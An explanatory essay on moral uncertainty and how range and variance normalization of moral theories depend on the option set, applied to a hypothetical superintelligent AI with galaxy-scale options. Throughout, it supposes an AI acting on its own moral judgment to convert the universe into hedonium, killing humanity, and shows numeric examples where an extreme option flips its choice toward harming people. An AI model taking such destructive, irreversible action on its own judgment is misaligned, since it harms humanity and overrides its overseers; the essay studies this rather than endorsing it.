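# How range and variance normalization depend on the available options, and what vast options do to moral hedging

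## Why an agent unsure about morality needs a common scale

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. Someone with £20 to spend may know how many mosquito nets the money would buy and still not know whether they have a duty to buy the nets instead of a restaurant meal. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with a case like this and argues, roughly, that such a person should weigh the competing moral theories by how likely each is to be true and how much is at stake according to each. Comparing the stakes across theories requires a common scale. Range normalization and variance normalization are two ways to build one, and both work from the options that the theories rank, so changing the options can change the weight of each theory.

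The effect could be very large for an agent with vast options. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI, far more capable than any human, whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. If the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. This would probably kill everyone, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. But what should the AI do if it gives some credence to a theory on which hedonium everywhere is best, and some to a theory on which destroying humanity is gravely wrong?

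Even if the pleasure theory is true, Bostrom leans towards a compromise in which the AI converts everything except a preserve for humanity, perhaps the Milky Way. This sacrifices very little of the good "in fractional terms". Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the fraction is irrelevant because the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, and the happiness lost there would dwarf every wrong ever committed on Earth. Part of this disagreement is about units. The preserve takes up a tiny share of what the AI could achieve, but that share is a staggering amount of pleasure. An AI weighing that loss against the wrong of killing everyone would have to know which measurement to use.

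### Expected choiceworthiness

A moral theory, in what follows, is a complete view that assigns a value to every option the agent might have. The value is the option's choiceworthiness: the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. The reasons need not concern consequences. A theory on which lying is wrong in itself gives lies a low choiceworthiness even when they do good. The agent's credence in a theory is its degree of belief that the theory is true, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each theory's value for an option by the credence in that theory, and adding up the results, gives the option's expected choiceworthiness:

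EC(A) = p₁ × v₁(A) + p₂ × v₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the agent's credence in theory 1, and v₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to theory 1. Under this proposal, the agent should choose the option with the highest total.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) illustrate the appeal with a case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100. Giving each half would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare.

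| Option | Only human welfare counts (50%) | Both count equally (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is second best on both theories, so Susan can be certain that it is not the ideal act. It is still clearly the best choice given her uncertainty, because it is only slightly wrong whichever theory is true, while each alternative risks a serious wrong.

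A simpler rule would have her follow whichever theory she finds most probable. That rule ignores how serious the possible wrong is. It also depends on how she counts theories, as MacAskill and Ord point out. An agent with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives 30 percent to each, she would follow the rival, although nothing has made it more plausible.

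The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes philosophers who hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever the agent believes about them. Most people in the debate find this hard to accept, since an agent has to decide somehow and has only its uncertain beliefs to go on. AI researchers have also taken up the framework of moral uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) shows how a credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness can serve as the reward that a learning system maximizes, and *Accounting for Context* (2026), a value-alignment paper, still models an agent with credences over ethical theories.

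### Why the numbers have no natural unit

Susan's table works because both of her theories give weight to Anne's welfare, and it is natural to suppose that they give it equal weight. Many pairs of theories have nothing like this in common.

The difficulty comes from how a theory gets its numbers. Suppose a theory ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, and the ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions. The ranking then fixes the relative sizes of differences in value. For instance, option B lies exactly halfway between A and C if getting B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. But the ranking fixes nothing more, so if a function v represents the theory, a × v + b does too, for any positive number a and any number b. The choice of b doesn't matter, since it shifts every option equally, but the choice of a does.

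Multiplying every value in the human-only column of Susan's table by 100 doesn't change the theory, which still ranks every option and every gamble the same way. But it does change the recommendation from splitting the drug to giving it all to Anne, because splitting now has an expected choiceworthiness of 2,499 and giving everything to Anne has 2,525. The switch comes at a multiplier of 48. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes this problem as measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit gets bigger numbers, and therefore more weight than is justified.

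In Susan's case one can reply that the multiplier of 100 is obviously the wrong choice. The standard example of a pair with no obviously right choice is total against average utilitarianism. On the total view, the best world has the greatest sum of happiness. On the average view, it has the greatest happiness per person. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness from x to x/2. On the total view the policy gains

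24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x,

and on the average view it loses x/2. If an agent takes both numbers at face value, it should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916 percent confident in the average view. Hedden calls this crazy, and it is hard to disagree.

The obvious repair is to multiply the average view's values by something large. With a multiplier of 12 billion, the two theories balance in this case for an agent with equal credence in each. But if the policy instead raises the population to 48 billion, again with average happiness halved, the total view outweighs the average view three to one. If the population rises only to 15 billion, the average view outweighs the total view four to one. It makes sense that the balance shifts as the population grows, since more people means more at stake on the total view but not on the average view. But as Hedden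 says, choosing a multiplier means choosing the population at which one theory starts to outweigh the other, and neither theory determines that point.

Looking for cases where the average and total views agree doesn't help either. They agree about worlds with one person, so one might set their values equal there. They also agree that, in worlds with two equally happy people, the step from happiness 4 to 10 is three times the step from 2 to 4. But if the values are equal for one-person worlds, the two-person worlds at happiness 10, 4 and 2 get values of 10, 4 and 2 on the average view and 20, 8 and 4 on the total view. Setting the values equal for two-person worlds instead makes them unequal for one-person worlds.

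Hedden concludes that there is no principled way to compare theories, and that maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore fails. That seems too strong as a general claim. MacAskill and colleagues point to pairs like Susan's, where two theories agree about humans and differ only over whether animals count, and the right comparison looks obvious. But the AI with the hedonium option has to compare a theory about quantities of pleasure with one about the wrongness of destroying people, and no shared quantity connects them.

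### Range and variance normalization

Normalization makes up for the missing unit by using a statistic of each theory's own values. One chooses an option set, computes the statistic over it for each theory, and rescales the theories so that the statistic is the same for all of them.

Range normalization rescales each theory so that its best and worst options are equally far apart:

v′(A) = v(A) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

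Variance normalization rescales each theory so that its values have the same variance across the option set:

v′(A) = (v(A) − mean value) ÷ standard deviation

The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Subtracting the mean when normalizing is only for convenience, since it shifts all of a theory's values by the same amount. Ted Lockhart proposed a version of range normalization in 2000. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for variance normalization instead in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, saying it better respects equal say, the principle that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions.

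MacAskill and colleagues use an example with three options and two theories, with 50 percent credence in each theory. The table below gives the original values and the results of both methods, with each option counted equally.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1, original | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory 2, original | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Expected, original | 5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Theory 1, range | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
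| Theory 2, range | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected, range | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Theory 1, variance | 0.82 | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| Theory 2, variance | −1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Expected, variance | −0.30 | 0.59 | −0.30 |

With the original numbers, C narrowly wins, but only because theory 2's numbers happen to be larger. After either rescaling, B wins easily, which seems right because it scores close to the top on both theories.

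The two methods agree here because the theories are mirror images of each other, apart from their units. They would disagree if theory 2 gave B, the middle option, a value of 50 instead of 90, because the range depends only on the two extreme values, while the variance depends on all of them. Theory 2's range would still be 100, but its standard deviation would fall from about 45 to about 41. Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, so it would give theory 2 roughly 10 percent more weight, relative to theory 1, than range normalization would.

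Range and variance normalization do not change the ratio between any two differences in value within a theory. In theory 2, the step from A to B is nine times the step from B to C. The steps become 0.9 and 0.1 after range normalization, and 2.00 and 0.22 after variance normalization, so the first is still nine times the second. An agent certain of theory 2 would therefore make exactly the same choices before and after. When philosophers say that normalization "compresses" a theory, they mean that its differences shrink relative to the differences in other theories. If hedonium everywhere is a trillion times better than some ordinary good deed, it remains a trillion times better after rescaling, but rescaling can change how much the hedonium or the good deed counts against a competing theory's verdict.

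### What the rescaled numbers are for

Someone who normalizes might be making any of three claims, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are careful to separate.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the most ambitious claim for normalization, which is that it measures how theories really compare because the gap between the best and worst options, or the standard deviation, is in fact the same size on every theory. They give a persuasive counterexample with two utilitarian theories, one on which only humans matter and another on which all sentient creatures do. A world with 100 humans and no animals is worth 100 on both. Adding 800 animals, each worth half a human, leaves the value at 100 on the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 on the other. Range normalization across these two worlds and an empty one scales the 500 down to 100, and the value of the 100 humans on that theory down to 20. Someone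 who came to believe that animals matter would therefore have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as before.

A different claim is that normalization prescribes a fair weighting, whatever the true comparison between theories may be. Even if far more really is at stake in almost every decision according to one theory, an agent might refuse to let that theory determine everything it does, much as a society might limit the influence of one person with extremely strong preferences. The standard objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, the agent should presumably weigh it accordingly.

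The third claim is that normalization supplies a scale where none exists. If there is no fact about how the stakes of two theories compare, normalization cannot misrepresent that comparison, and an agent that wants to weigh the theories needs some principled way to do it. MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalization only for this case.

The scale's dependence on the options is more troubling if normalization describes a fact about how theories compare than if it only supplies a scale where there was none. In the first case, the scale should stay the same from one decision to the next, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say, and a new option that shifted it would be evidence of a mistake. In the second case, a shift contradicts no fact about the theories. MacAskill and colleagues rely on this when they tentatively defend recalculating the scale for each decision.

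## Deciding which options count, and how much

Recalculating the scale for each decision is only one way to use the two formulas, since both require a list of options but don't specify what belongs on it. The list could contain the options the agent has now, those it might ever have, or every conceivable option. These lists give very different results for an AI that may one day control galaxies, because the first grows with the AI's powers, while the other two already include whatever it might become able to do.

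### Narrow and broad normalization

Narrow normalization rescales each theory for each decision, using only the options then available, as Lockhart's proposal does. Broad normalization rescales each theory once, over all the decisions the agent might face. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compute a theory's range or variance in every option set the agent might face, average the results weighted by each set's probability, and use that average to set the theory's scale for every decision.

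Suppose someone has 70 percent credence in utilitarianism and 30 percent in a Kantian theory, and is equally likely to face either of two decisions. One is whether to tell a convenient lie or the truth. The other is whether to leave a fortune to malaria control or to the school that once gave them a scholarship. Utilitarianism favours the lie and malaria control, while the Kantian theory favours the truth and, for reasons of gratitude, the school. The table uses invented numbers and range normalization to show how far apart the two options in each decision are on each theory.

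| | Lie or truth | Malaria control or school |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian gap, original | 2 | 98 |
| Kantian gap, original | 8 | 2 |
| Utilitarian gap, narrow | 1 | 1 |
| Kantian gap, narrow | 1 | 1 |
| Utilitarian gap, broad (divided by 50) | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Kantian gap, broad (divided by 5) | 1.6 | 0.4 |

After narrow normalization, utilitarianism wins both decisions by 0.7 to 0.3. After broad normalization, the theory with more at stake in each decision wins it, so the person should tell the truth, by 0.48 to 0.028, and still give the money to malaria control, by 1.37 to 0.12.

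Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad form mainly because narrow methods cannot reflect that a choice may matter more to one theory than to another. Telling a lie, for example, may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. When there are only two options, every narrow method of this kind reduces to adding up the credence on each side. They also show that narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, which they consider a reason to reject these methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. Even so, two of those colleagues, MacAskill and Ord, co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, which tentatively defends the narrow form.

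Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the broad form has a drawback. To apply it, an agent must know roughly where an option lies in the whole distribution of options it might ever have, and it rarely will. Someone tempted to lie can compare lying with telling the truth, but would struggle to rank the lie among everything they might do in a lifetime, including as a castaway or a head of state. They reply that broad normalization is a criterion of rightness, meaning a standard for which choice is correct, and that agents may need a different procedure for making decisions. This is a fair reply for a philosophical theory, but it is less help to anyone building an AI that weighs theories, because the AI needs a procedure it can carry out.

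Sepielli suggested using every conceivable option instead, which would spare the agent from estimating which options it might face. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on the alternatives. Rescuing one person from a fire may be admirable if the only alternative is rescuing nobody, but wrong if the agent could have rescued two people at no extra risk. Such an option has no single value to use in the normalization. For theories like the one that favours hedonium, there is also no best conceivable option and no finite range to divide by, because one can always conceive of a larger amount of pleasure.

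### Why variance needs weights

A theory's range over a set of options depends only on which options are in the set. Its variance is an average, so it also depends on a measure over the options, which assigns each option a weight for how much it counts.

In the earlier three-option example, theory 2 gave the options values of 0, 90 and 100. If all three count equally, the standard deviation is about 45. If the first has a weight of 2 percent and the others 49 percent each, the standard deviation falls to about 14, so after rescaling, every difference in value on theory 2 is more than three times as large as it would be with equal weights. The range is 100 in both cases. Broad range normalization ignores how likely each option is within a set, but it averages over sets, so it still depends on how likely the agent is to face each set.

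In their formal treatment, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by how likely they are to turn up. Up to a constant factor, a theory's variance is then

the sum, over all pairs of options A and B, of P(A) × P(B) × (v(A) − v(B))²

where P(A) is the probability that A will be among the options in a decision. A very improbable option adds little to this sum, unless the theory values it so differently from the rest that the squared difference makes up for the low probability. The derivation assumes that the chance of meeting one option doesn't depend on which others are present. This looks doubtful for an AI that can reach other galaxies, because an AI with the option of converting all of them also has the option of converting half.

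The agent's current credences are the natural choice for these probabilities, since it already has beliefs about what it will be able to do, but those beliefs can change. An AI that thinks it will probably never leave Earth gives little weight to options involving other galaxies. Once it designs a spacecraft that works, it gives those options much more weight. This changes the moral theories' relative weights, even though the AI has learned only about engineering.

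Such a shift is a mistake if normalization describes how theories really compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also see a practical problem for any agent that uses its current credences. The agent might have to choose option A knowing that it will then wish it had chosen B, because choosing A changes the measure and so the scale. They don't rule out the approach, and they say their other arguments would carry over to it.

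Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the agent's fundamental prior, the credences it starts from before taking any evidence into account. Evidence cannot change this prior, so the scale stays fixed. Subjective Bayesians think an agent's prior is just a fact about its psychology, while objective Bayesians think there are facts that constrain what the prior should be. On the subjective view, at least, two agents with the same options and the same credences in moral theories could reach different decisions because they started from different priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this variation. It is also hard to see how an agent would work out its own prior, such as the probability it would give, with no evidence at all, to one day having a galaxy at its disposal.

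### Counting the same option many times

An agent without a usable prior might count every option equally, as in the previous section's tables. The variance then depends on how finely the agent divides up its options.

In the earlier example, theory 1 gave options A, B and C values of 10, 9 and 0, and theory 2 gave them 0, 90 and 100. Suppose A has eight versions, which differ only in the colour of the ink the agent uses to sign an order. The list now has ten options, and each theory gives all eight versions of A the same value.

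| | Three options | A split into eight |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1, range | 10 | 10 |
| Theory 2, range | 100 | 100 |
| Theory 1, standard deviation | 4.50 | 2.98 |
| Theory 2, standard deviation | 44.97 | 38.07 |

The split lowers both standard deviations, but it lowers theory 1's more, because nine of the ten options now have values of 9 or 10 on that theory. Theory 1 gains about 28 percent in weight relative to theory 2. With equal credence in the two theories, A and C tied before the split. Now every version of A beats C, even though the split added only a choice of ink.

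One test of a method is whether it is indifferent to cloning, meaning that the result stays the same when the agent adds an option that every theory it takes seriously values exactly like an existing one. Range normalization passes, because copies cannot change the highest or lowest value. Variance normalization fails, as do the methods that equalize the average difference between options, the gap between the best option and the mean, or the gap between the mean and the worst option. All of these average over options, and adding copies gives the copied option more weight in the average.

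A suitable measure solves the problem for variance. If the eight versions of A share the weight that A had alone, the standard deviations return to 4.50 and 44.97. But somebody has to decide which options are versions of the same thing. This is easy when the versions differ only in ink, and much harder when they differ slightly in ways that matter according to some theory, as the options of a space-faring AI would.

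### How much a superintelligence could do

The expansion of the universe limits what any agent starting from Earth can reach. Because the expansion is accelerating, even light sent today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years. The region within it contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach.

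Other estimates of the number of stars are consistent with this. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* uses 10²². *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever reach at about 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of Ord's range.

An actual AI would reach less, because these figures assume travel at the speed of light. The distance it can cover is proportional to its speed, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so an AI limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Delay matters less, because although about three galaxies become unreachable each year, Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of the total. These estimates assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

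How many lives this could support depends on the kind of life. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, reports two lower bounds from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people count. The smaller figure is based, roughly, on the assumption that one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. The larger is based on the total number of computational operations, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the book, gives as at least 10⁸⁵, or about 10²⁷ per life. On these bounds, a theory on which digital happiness counts therefore has at least 10²³ times as many lives at stake as one on which only biological humans count.

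The choice of measure matters far more with options on this scale than it did with eight colours of ink. Suppose that on one theory, the impartial theory, value is proportional to the resources put to the best use, and each of the 20 billion galaxies is worth the same. The AI can convert as many galaxies as it likes. If it lists its options by how many galaxies it converts, from none to all, and counts each number equally, the standard deviation is about 5.8 billion galaxies. If it instead lists them by which galaxies it converts, and counts each set equally, there are 2 to the power of 20 billion options. Nearly all of these convert almost exactly half the galaxies, just as a very long run of coin tosses nearly always comes up heads about half the time, so the standard deviation falls to about 71,000 galaxies. Variance normalization would therefore give the impartial theory's differences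 in value roughly 80,000 times as much weight on the second list as on the first, although both lists describe the same powers and have the same range.

Additional resources widen the range of some theories more than others. Forethought notes that if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. If value has an upper limit, a much smaller civilization might come close to the best outcome, and the other galaxies would then add almost nothing to the theory's range. This holds only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Value is nearly proportional to resources over such a small change, so in practice the theory behaves like one without a limit.

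### Whether the total is finite

The impartial theory has a range only if the value an agent can bring about is limited. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that physics limits it. The reachable region is finite, and so is the time available for doing anything valuable in it, since matter eventually decays and the universe runs down. A finite region can also hold only a finite amount of information, which they put at around 10¹²² bits for the reachable universe, so the number of possible outcomes is finite. Anything that may exist beyond the reachable region is irrelevant to a decision because no decision can affect it.

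A moral theory could treat some things as infinitely more important than others, so that, for example, no amount of pleasure could make up for the destruction of humanity. Sandberg and Manheim argue that in a finite universe, a large enough finite number can replace the infinite value. If the universe has room for at most M units of pleasure, valuing humanity's survival at M + 1 ranks it above all the pleasure there could ever be.

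This works when outcomes are certain, but not for gambles. If survival outranks all pleasure, presumably even a one-in-ten chance of it does too, yet a tenth of M + 1 is less than M. A larger number would fix this case, but smaller probabilities would need still larger numbers. Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue that probabilities also have a lower limit. If no possible evidence could convince an agent that an outcome had occurred, they say, its probability is too small to matter for decisions. Their limit is so low that writing it as a decimal would take more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is above zero, so some finite value for survival would be large enough.

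They concede that they cannot rule out that current physics is wrong, and that any chance of infinite value would make the expected value infinite. This is a bigger problem for the broad method than for the narrow one, which could at least include only the options the AI has good evidence for. A fundamental prior is set before considering the astronomical evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating. It presumably gives some probability to universes where expansion never accelerates and matter never decays, in which an agent could go on creating value forever. Under such a prior, the impartial theory might have no finite average range, and its variance might be infinite. To get a finite scale, one has to leave such universes out or show that their contribution is finite, and the physics of the actual universe is not enough to do either.

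### What happens when the options grow

Setting that problem aside, suppose an AI can decide how to use at most one galaxy, and then becomes able to reach all 20 billion. Suppose also that its fundamental prior gave a probability of one in a billion to a decision over all 20 billion galaxies and the remaining probability to a decision over one, and that its credence in the larger decision was still one in a billion just before the discovery. On the impartial theory, the expected range under the prior is then about 1 + 20 = 21 galaxies. The table shows how much converting one galaxy counts after range normalization.

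| Options used to set the scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Those available now (narrow) | 1 | 1/20 billion |
| Those it might face, by current credence | 1/21 | 1/20 billion |
| Those it might face, by fundamental prior (broad) | 1/21 | 1/21 |
| Everything conceivable | undefined | undefined |

The second row assumes that, after the discovery, the AI expects all its decisions to be about the full 20 billion galaxies. Only the broad scale based on the prior does not change, because it allowed for the larger option set from the start.

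However, the impartial theory's stakes can still be large on a fixed scale. The narrow method gives every decision a range of 1, including the decision about all 20 billion galaxies. On the broad scale, that decision has a range of about 950 million (20 billion divided by 21). How this compares with the stakes on a theory that forbids destroying humanity depends on that theory's own average across the decisions the AI might face.

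The broad result also depends heavily on the prior. If the AI had started with a probability of one in a million instead of one in a billion, the expected range would be about 20,000 galaxies. Each galaxy would then count for roughly a thousandth as much in every decision the AI made.

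## Scaling theories by their range

The narrow form of range normalization needs no prior, only each theory's values for the best and worst available options. This makes the range the easiest statistic to build a scale from, but a single new option can increase a theory's range a thousandfold and so greatly change the scale.

### Lockhart's principle and the zero-one rule

Under Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, an agent making a decision should assign one degree of rightness to every theory's best available act and another to every theory's worst. Lockhart made an exception for a theory on which all the available acts are equally right. Such a theory has no gap between best and worst to rescale, so the agent should count every act as maximally right on it, and the theory then makes no difference to the choice.

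Hedden describes the principle as a version of the zero-one rule, an older proposal for comparing how strongly different people want things. A person's preferences don't fix the unit of their utility, just as a moral theory doesn't fix the unit of its choiceworthiness. The zero-one rule fixes the unit by giving each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that rescaling people's utilities this way and adding them up is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms. The axioms are weakened versions of plausible conditions that Kenneth Arrow proved no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy together.

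The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare the strength of people's preferences, and that it is unfair. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments for the first claim fail. The charge of unfairness is easier to sympathize with, because if tea and coffee are the only alternatives, the rule gives someone who mildly prefers tea as much influence as someone with a dangerous tea allergy.

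Lockhart expected people to call his principle ad hoc. He replied, in a passage MacAskill and colleagues quote, that it is a principle of "fair competition among moral theories", like counting every qualified voter's vote equally however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which voters score each candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the candidate with the highest total wins. The comparison is closest when every voter gives their favourite candidate a 10 and their least favourite a 0.

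Fairness alone doesn't justify the zero-one rule, as Amartya Sen objected in 1970, because other scales look just as fair. One could instead give each person's worst alternative a 0 and make the person's utilities for all the alternatives add up to 1. If everyone ranks the same number of alternatives, this equalizes the gap between the mean and the worst. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) raises objections about the consistency of Lockhart's principle. He also calls it arbitrary and asks why one shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the best. Leicht (2023) has since defended a scale close to Sen's. It fixes the sum of each theory's values across the options, much as cumulative voting gives each voter a fixed number of points to distribute.

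Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some scales respect equal say better than others. Suppose there are ten options. On one theory, nine are worth 10 and one is worth 0. A second theory is the reverse, with nine worth 0 and one worth 10. It would be odd to give either theory more weight than the other. But the gap between the mean and the worst option is 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second, so Sen's alternative would give differences on the second theory nine times the weight. Sepielli's alternative would do the reverse. Range normalization treats the theories alike, because the range is 10 on both. The example shows that the two alternatives are worse than the range, but not that the range is the right choice.

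### What a difference counts for

Suppose a theory values option A above option B by an amount d, and the theory's range is R. After range normalization, the difference is

v′(A) − v′(B) = d ÷ R

The unit cancels out, so all that remains is the share of the theory's range that lies between the two options. A difference of 50 on a theory with a range of 200 counts for a quarter. Multiplying by the credence p gives the theory's influence on the choice between A and B, which is p × d ÷ R. If theory 1 favours A and theory 2 favours B, the agent should prefer A to B when

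p₁ × d₁ ÷ R₁ > p₂ × d₂ ÷ R₂

In a narrow normalization with only two options, d equals R for every theory that isn't indifferent, so the method cannot reflect differences in stakes. Sepielli (2006) makes this objection to Lockhart's principle in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

Hedden illustrates the problem with a choice about whether to create ten billion people on another planet. They would be less happy than the average person on Earth by about as much as a hangnail makes someone less happy. Creating them would raise total happiness enormously and lower average happiness only a little. Lockhart's principle rules out saying that this choice matters more on the total view than on the average view. Hedden objects that nothing supports ruling this out in advance, though he doesn't claim that the choice does matter more on the total view, because he thinks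 nobody can compare the two theories at all.

The principle also behaves strangely when a theory is nearly indifferent. A theory on which two acts are exactly equal has no influence on the choice between them, but if one is even slightly better, the theory has as much influence as its credence allows. Broad normalization avoids this jump, because a tiny difference in one decision is a tiny share of the theory's average range. But it cannot represent a theory on which no act is ever much better than any other, such as the views close to moral nihilism that Hedden mentions. Rescaling makes the small differences on such a view as large as the gap between utopia and catastrophe on utilitarianism.

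### How an option that nobody would choose can reverse a decision

A difference of d counts for d ÷ R, so a new option that changes R changes how much the difference counts, even if d stays the same. Two examples with invented numbers show this. Each starts with a choice between A, which spares humanity, and B, which harms it, and then adds an extreme option E. The normalization is narrow, and each theory's scale runs from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

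In the first example, the AI has a credence of 0.6 in the impartial theory and 0.4 in the protective theory. E might be an act that destroys humanity and fills a large region of space with suffering. On the impartial theory, E is a hundred times as far below A as B is above A. On the protective theory, E is as bad as B, because only what happens to humanity matters on that theory.

| | A (spare humanity) | B (harm it) | E (extreme option) |
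|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory (0.6), original | 0 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Protective theory (0.4), original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected, without E | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
| Impartial theory, rescaled with E | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Protective theory, rescaled with E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected, with E | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0 |

Without E, B wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Adding E increases the impartial theory's range from 10 to 1,010, so the difference between A and B falls from 100 percent of the range to about 1 percent. The protective theory's range is still 1. A now wins by about 0.99 to 0.60, so adding an option that the AI would never take changes its choice from B to A and saves humanity from harm.

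In the second example, the protective theory has the higher credence, 0.6, and E is extreme on that theory instead. E might be an elaborate cruelty to humanity that is far worse than the harm in B and puts no additional resources to good use.

| | A (spare humanity) | B (harm it) | E (extreme option) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective theory (0.6), original | 1 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Impartial theory (0.4), original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
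| Expected, without E | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Protective theory, rescaled with E | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Impartial theory, rescaled with E | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected, with E | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |

A wins by 0.60 to 0.40 without E, but adding E makes B win by about 1.00 to 0.60. On the protective theory, the harm to humanity in B is as bad as before, but E is so much worse that this harm now takes up only a thousandth of the theory's range.

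An extreme option weakens any theory on which it is extreme, so it can either remove humanity's protection or create it. To tell which will happen, we would have to know not only that an AI has vast options, but also on which theories those options are extreme and by how much.

These decisions would reverse even if E were much less bad than −1,000. In both examples the favoured theory starts with one and a half times the credence of its rival, so the verdict changes once the favoured theory's range grows by more than half. This happens when E is worse than −5 in the first example and worse than −0.5 in the second. Setting E at −1,000 makes the reversal more robust, because the AI would then need a credence of more than 99 percent in the impartial theory to choose B in the first example, and more than 99.9 percent in the protective theory to choose A in the second.

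A broad normalization reduces the effect by accounting for how likely E is to be available. Suppose the AI's prior assigns a probability of one in a thousand to facing a decision that includes E, and the rest to the choice between A and B alone. In the first example, the impartial theory's expected range rises only from 10 to 11, and B still wins. In the second, the protective theory's expected range doubles from 1 to 2, which is enough to make B win there too. So a remote possibility can still reverse a decision if it is extreme enough to offset its low probability.

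Switching to the scales that Sen and Sepielli mentioned doesn't help. In the first example, if all options count equally, adding E raises the gap between the best option and the mean from 5 to 340 on the impartial theory, and the gap between the mean and the worst option from 5 to 670. On the protective theory, both gaps stay below 1. A wins on either scale, as it does with the range.

### Is the reversal a mistake?

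These examples violate a condition that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It says, roughly, that the ranking of two alternatives should depend only on how people, or in this case theories, rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken this condition more than any other to arrive at the zero-one rule. They drop the requirement that society's ranking ignore how intense people's preferences are. To explain why, they quote an argument that any evidence of a strong preference between two things has to come from how the person compares both with other things.

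On this argument, E is relevant to the first example after all. When A and B were the only options, the gap of 10 between them looked as large as any gap could be. E gives us something to compare that gap with, which suggests that the choice between A and B is minor on the impartial theory. This seems reasonable as a way to measure the stakes within a single theory. But the AI uses the same number to set the impartial theory's weight relative to the protective theory, and E provides no information about how the two theories' stakes compare. Someone could equally conclude that E shows how much is at stake on the impartial theory in general, and that the theory deserves more weight rather than less.

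Range normalization also gives the worst option a troubling amount of influence, given that the AI would never choose it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay that grew out of joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, makes this criticism. The method measures the distance from perfect dystopia to perfect utopia, and it isn't clear why the dystopia should matter. Counting it also seems to leave an agent open to extortion. In the second example, anyone who could give the AI the opportunity to commit some new atrocity against humanity could weaken the theory that protects humanity, even if the AI never committed it.

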